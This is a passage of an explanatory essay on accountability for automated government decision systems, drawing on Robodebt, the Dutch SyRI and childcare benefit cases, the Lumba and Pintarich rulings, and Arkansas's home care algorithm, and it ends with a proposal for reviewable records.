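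In early 2017, after strong public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. Serena Wilson, a senior official in social services, left her department's 2014 legal advice out of its first reply. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, she knowingly made misleading statements in the second reply, including that the plan for averaging had changed after her department raised concerns in 2015, and that because of this change the department no longer thought the scheme needed new legislation.

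In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating lawfully. The department could now cite an independent report in its defence, though that report depended on what officials had chosen to tell the Ombudsman. The scheme ran for more than two more years, until the government's chief legal adviser concluded in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The Royal Commission also criticized the Ombudsman. According to The Canberra Times, it said he should have seriously considered getting separate legal advice when neither department had settled the question.

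The human services department publicly maintained that it had not changed how it assessed income. Colleen Taylor, an employee there, feared that the head of the department was being misled. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her email warning of "a very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts.

The public account was partly true. Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when Cabinet approved the scheme and later became prime minister, told the Royal Commission that averaging was an established practice, but the Commission rejected this. Morrison (2026) argues in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the anti-corruption investigation supports him. But staff had previously checked cases by hand, and the new scheme was meant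 to carry out 866,857 checks. Someone who heard only that averaging was not new would have badly underestimated the change.

In 2020 the government reached a settlement worth A$1.2 billion with victims. In March 2026, nine years after Wilson misled the Ombudsman, the anti-corruption commission found that she and Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and that the four other people it investigated, including Morrison, had not. It referred nobody for prosecution, because courts could not use key admissions people had made during its investigation and the remaining evidence was too weak for a criminal trial.

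### A court that refused to take the state's word

Investigators spent years proving what Australian officials had known. A Dutch court took a quicker approach in its 2020 ruling on SyRI, a system that combined records from many government agencies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud.

Civil rights groups argued that SyRI might be using advanced machine learning to profile people. The Dutch state replied that it only compared data using a fairly simple set of indicators. The state would not publish the indicators or the model, because people might adjust their behaviour to avoid being flagged. The District Court of The Hague said it couldn't assess whether the state's account was correct, because the state had given the court no verifiable information either.

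The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI did not sufficiently protect people's privacy, partly because nobody could check how the system worked. The state didn't automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so they could hardly contest the result. The court ruled that the law had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

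Nobody had shown that the state's description was false, but this approach didn't require proof of that. The state had the evidence and chose to keep it secret, so the uncertainty counted against it. This is fair to people who could never have obtained the evidence themselves. The judgment doesn't make every unverifiable system unlawful, though, because SyRI drew on an unusually wide range of personal data, and the court was judging the legislation rather than an individual decision.

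Another Dutch scandal shows why courts might want more than an official's assurance. To help assess childcare benefit claims, the tax authority used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) reports that victims who challenged the system were told that officials could not see the data it had used.

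### Which one counts, the rule or the output?

If the published rule is a law, it overrides the system's output. Households in Spain were entitled to their electricity discount even when the BOSCO program wrongly refused it, and Australia had to repay money it had wrongly taken from people by averaging their income.

English courts can often enforce this without understanding the program. Cobbe and colleagues explain that judges reviewing official decisions mostly ask whether the official followed a proper process. An official must consider the relevant facts, ignore irrelevant ones and not rely on false ones. If the rule requires net income but the program used gross income, the office considered the wrong fact. To establish this, a judge only needs to know which figure the program used.

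Many published rules are only policies, which an agency can change without going to parliament. The UK Supreme Court ruled on one such policy in *Lumba* (2011). From 2006 to 2008, the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences while officials considered whether to deport them. Under a secret policy, officials detained almost all of them. The court held that this was unlawful because people are entitled to have their cases decided under the published policy unless the agency has a good reason to depart from it. But Lumba, one of the detainees, received only nominal damages because the Home Office would have detained him under the published policy too.

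Sometimes a system's output is better for the person than the rule it is meant to apply. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the office then told him that he still owed interest. An officer had entered some details into a program that produced the letter from a template, and had not intended to cancel the interest.

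In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. The tax office's letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so there was no decision to bind the office. Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies increasingly decided things without human thought, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency sends them.

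The majority's reasoning could also help people who receive an unfavourable letter. If a program's output is not a decision until a person has thought about it, a demand for money that nobody considered might have no legal force, though most people who receive such a demand will pay it. Some Australian laws, including social security law, avoid the problem by treating the program's output as the responsible official's own decision.

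Kerr's view seems fairer when an operator has the power to grant what its letter promises, since the operator chose the software and the recipient can't see inside it. It works less well if the letter promises something the law forbids, because an error in a template shouldn't cancel a tax that the law requires.

### The vendor, the operator and the person who signs

When many people contribute to a failure, each can truthfully say that somebody else was responsible for part of it. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. For example, an official may sign a description of a program she has never seen, based on a summary from a manager who relied on the vendor's brochure.

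The operator should answer to the person affected, because it chose the system and used it to make the decision. A tenant has no contract with the vendor and may not know its name. In Arkansas, the vendor made the coding mistake, but only the state could restore anyone's hours. The operator can then try to recover its costs from the vendor, but it needs a contract that specifies what the program must do. Cobbe and colleagues add that operators should be able to audit suppliers and make them provide information. An operator that signs away those rights can't use the vendor's secrecy as an excuse.

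An official who signs a description should have good reason to believe it. She doesn't have to read the code, but she should know who tested the program, when, and against what. She also has to pass on bad news. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) argues that public servants must obey the law themselves and clearly advise ministers against breaking it.

Courts may let people sue officials personally. Three people in Arkansas's home care program sued several state officials for violating their right to fair procedure. The Eighth Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, lists at least one official as a defendant in both his individual and official capacities, and Justia's *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022) reports that the court refused to dismiss the case. The threat of a personal lawsuit could make officials more careful about what they sign, or more reluctant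 to sign anything specific.

### Error, neglect and deceit

How much blame anyone deserves depends on what they knew and when. The programmer who confused gross and net income made an honest mistake. If the office had tested the program sensibly, it should correct the code and the past decisions, and there may be nobody to punish.

A description and its system usually begin to differ without anyone intending it. When the tax office starts to count child maintenance as income, the housing office may not hear about it. Suppose clerks notice in March that the program is refusing more single parents, and tell a manager, who does nothing until December. The manager is to blame for most of the refusals after March, but not for those in February. If the office has no procedure for noticing such changes, it shares the blame from the start.

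If the manager tells the council in June that the program is working as described, the neglect has become deceit. That calls for discipline or legal penalties, and somebody also has to re-examine whatever else the manager told the council.

The tenant's loss is the same in all three cases. If the office wrongly refused her €300 a month for nine months, it owes her €2,700, whether the cause was an honest mistake or a lie. Compensation should therefore not wait for a finding about anyone's state of mind. The Australian anti-corruption commission heard evidence on 35 days and examined 39 people in private hearings before it reached conclusions about six of them, and few tenants could wait that long for money to pay their rent.

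Operators also need to look for everyone affected, not just those who complained. When Arkansas officials learned that the program had miscoded cerebral palsy, some suggested in emails that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to the missing hours. Those people could hardly have appealed an error the department itself hadn't noticed. Another official eventually wrote that compensating them felt right.

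### Is a false description worse than none?

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that a weak audit can give false assurance that a system meets legal or ethical standards, and so protect practices that a proper audit would have exposed. A false description could do the same, particularly if it looks official, by reassuring people who might have been suspicious of the system if they knew nothing about it.

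In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal policies partly because outsiders expect them to. Following the policies closely might interfere with the work, so organizations let their practices differ from the policies and avoid inspections that would reveal the gap. A published description might therefore differ from the system even if nobody planned to deceive. For example, a housing office could publish an excellent description because the ministry expects one, while the people who run the program never read it.

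Operators also decide what their descriptions include. Busuioc and colleagues object that when an operator explains its documents without releasing them, nobody outside checks whether the explanation is accurate. They would rather outsiders see the originals.

A public lie is easier to challenge than silence, so the earlier reply to Onora O'Neill also applies here. Arkansas's letter about "the same services" became an exhibit in court. The anti-corruption commission could judge Wilson's conduct partly because her department had answered the Ombudsman in writing. If she had refused to answer, it would have been harder to show she had misled anyone.

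Both arguments are right, but about different periods. Until someone tests it, a false description can do more harm than publishing nothing, because an overseer may believe it and stop looking. The Ombudsman's favourable report in 2017 is the clearest example. Once a test shows that the description is false, having it in writing makes it easier to hold the operator responsible. That does little for the people who lost money in the meantime, so it matters a great deal how long the falsehood lasts.

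Silence is the better alternative only if it makes people suspicious, and most people don't suspect a system they have never heard of. A forum can hold an operator's silence against it, as the Dutch court did. Where courts do that, operators have less to gain from saying nothing, and an overseer has less reason to accept a vague reassurance in place of evidence.

### Keeping records of what happened

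Cobbe and colleagues propose that operators make the whole process reviewable, which means keeping enough records for an outsider to reconstruct and assess what happened. These records can show how a system worked on a particular day, including what the people around it did, whereas a description states how it is supposed to work.

They divide the process into four stages. For the housing office's program, the records might look like this:

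| Stage | Records to keep | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The contract, the legal rule and the assessment of risks | Whether the office asked for net or gross income |
| Building | Data used, changes to the program and test results | When the wrong field entered the code, and who approved it |
| Decision-making | Program version, inputs, output and the clerk's action | Which figure the program used for one tenant |
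| Investigation | Complaints, audits and corrections | Whether managers knew about the fault and when |

The records in the third row would have settled the tenant's appeal in minutes. Her record would have shown an income of €1,700 and her payslip would have shown that this was her gross income, so nobody would have had to explain the program. Cobbe and colleagues stress that these records must capture what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from manuals and specifications.

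Records of the earlier stages help investigators assign blame. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for when people don't record something because it never occurs to them that anyone will need it. The Robodebt investigators had thousands of documents and still found gaps. The human services department had paid the consultancy PwC for a report on the scheme but never received the final version. When the anti-corruption commission asked who had decided this, PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded a decision or instruction from the department.

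Few people affected by a program want to study how it works, and reviewability doesn't require them to, because an auditor or court can examine the records for them. Each reviewer needs different records, and Cobbe and colleagues want operators to work out in advance who might question them and what those people would need. For example, a court may want the full history of one refusal, while the council committee needs a count of refusals by income group.

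The approach has drawbacks. Files that trace every decision about a household contain a lot of private information, which the police or immigration authorities might want and thieves could steal. Storing everything would be expensive. The records could also be false, because the operator writes them. Publishing a commitment to each day's log would expose later changes but not entries that were false from the start.

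A forum must also be able to demand the original documents. The Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt asked for the social services department's legal advice, and the department eventually sent the 2014 advice with an explanation of why it no longer applied. It did not send the instructions the lawyers had worked from. The Royal Commission found that those instructions described essentially the scheme the government later built, so they would have shown that the explanation was false.
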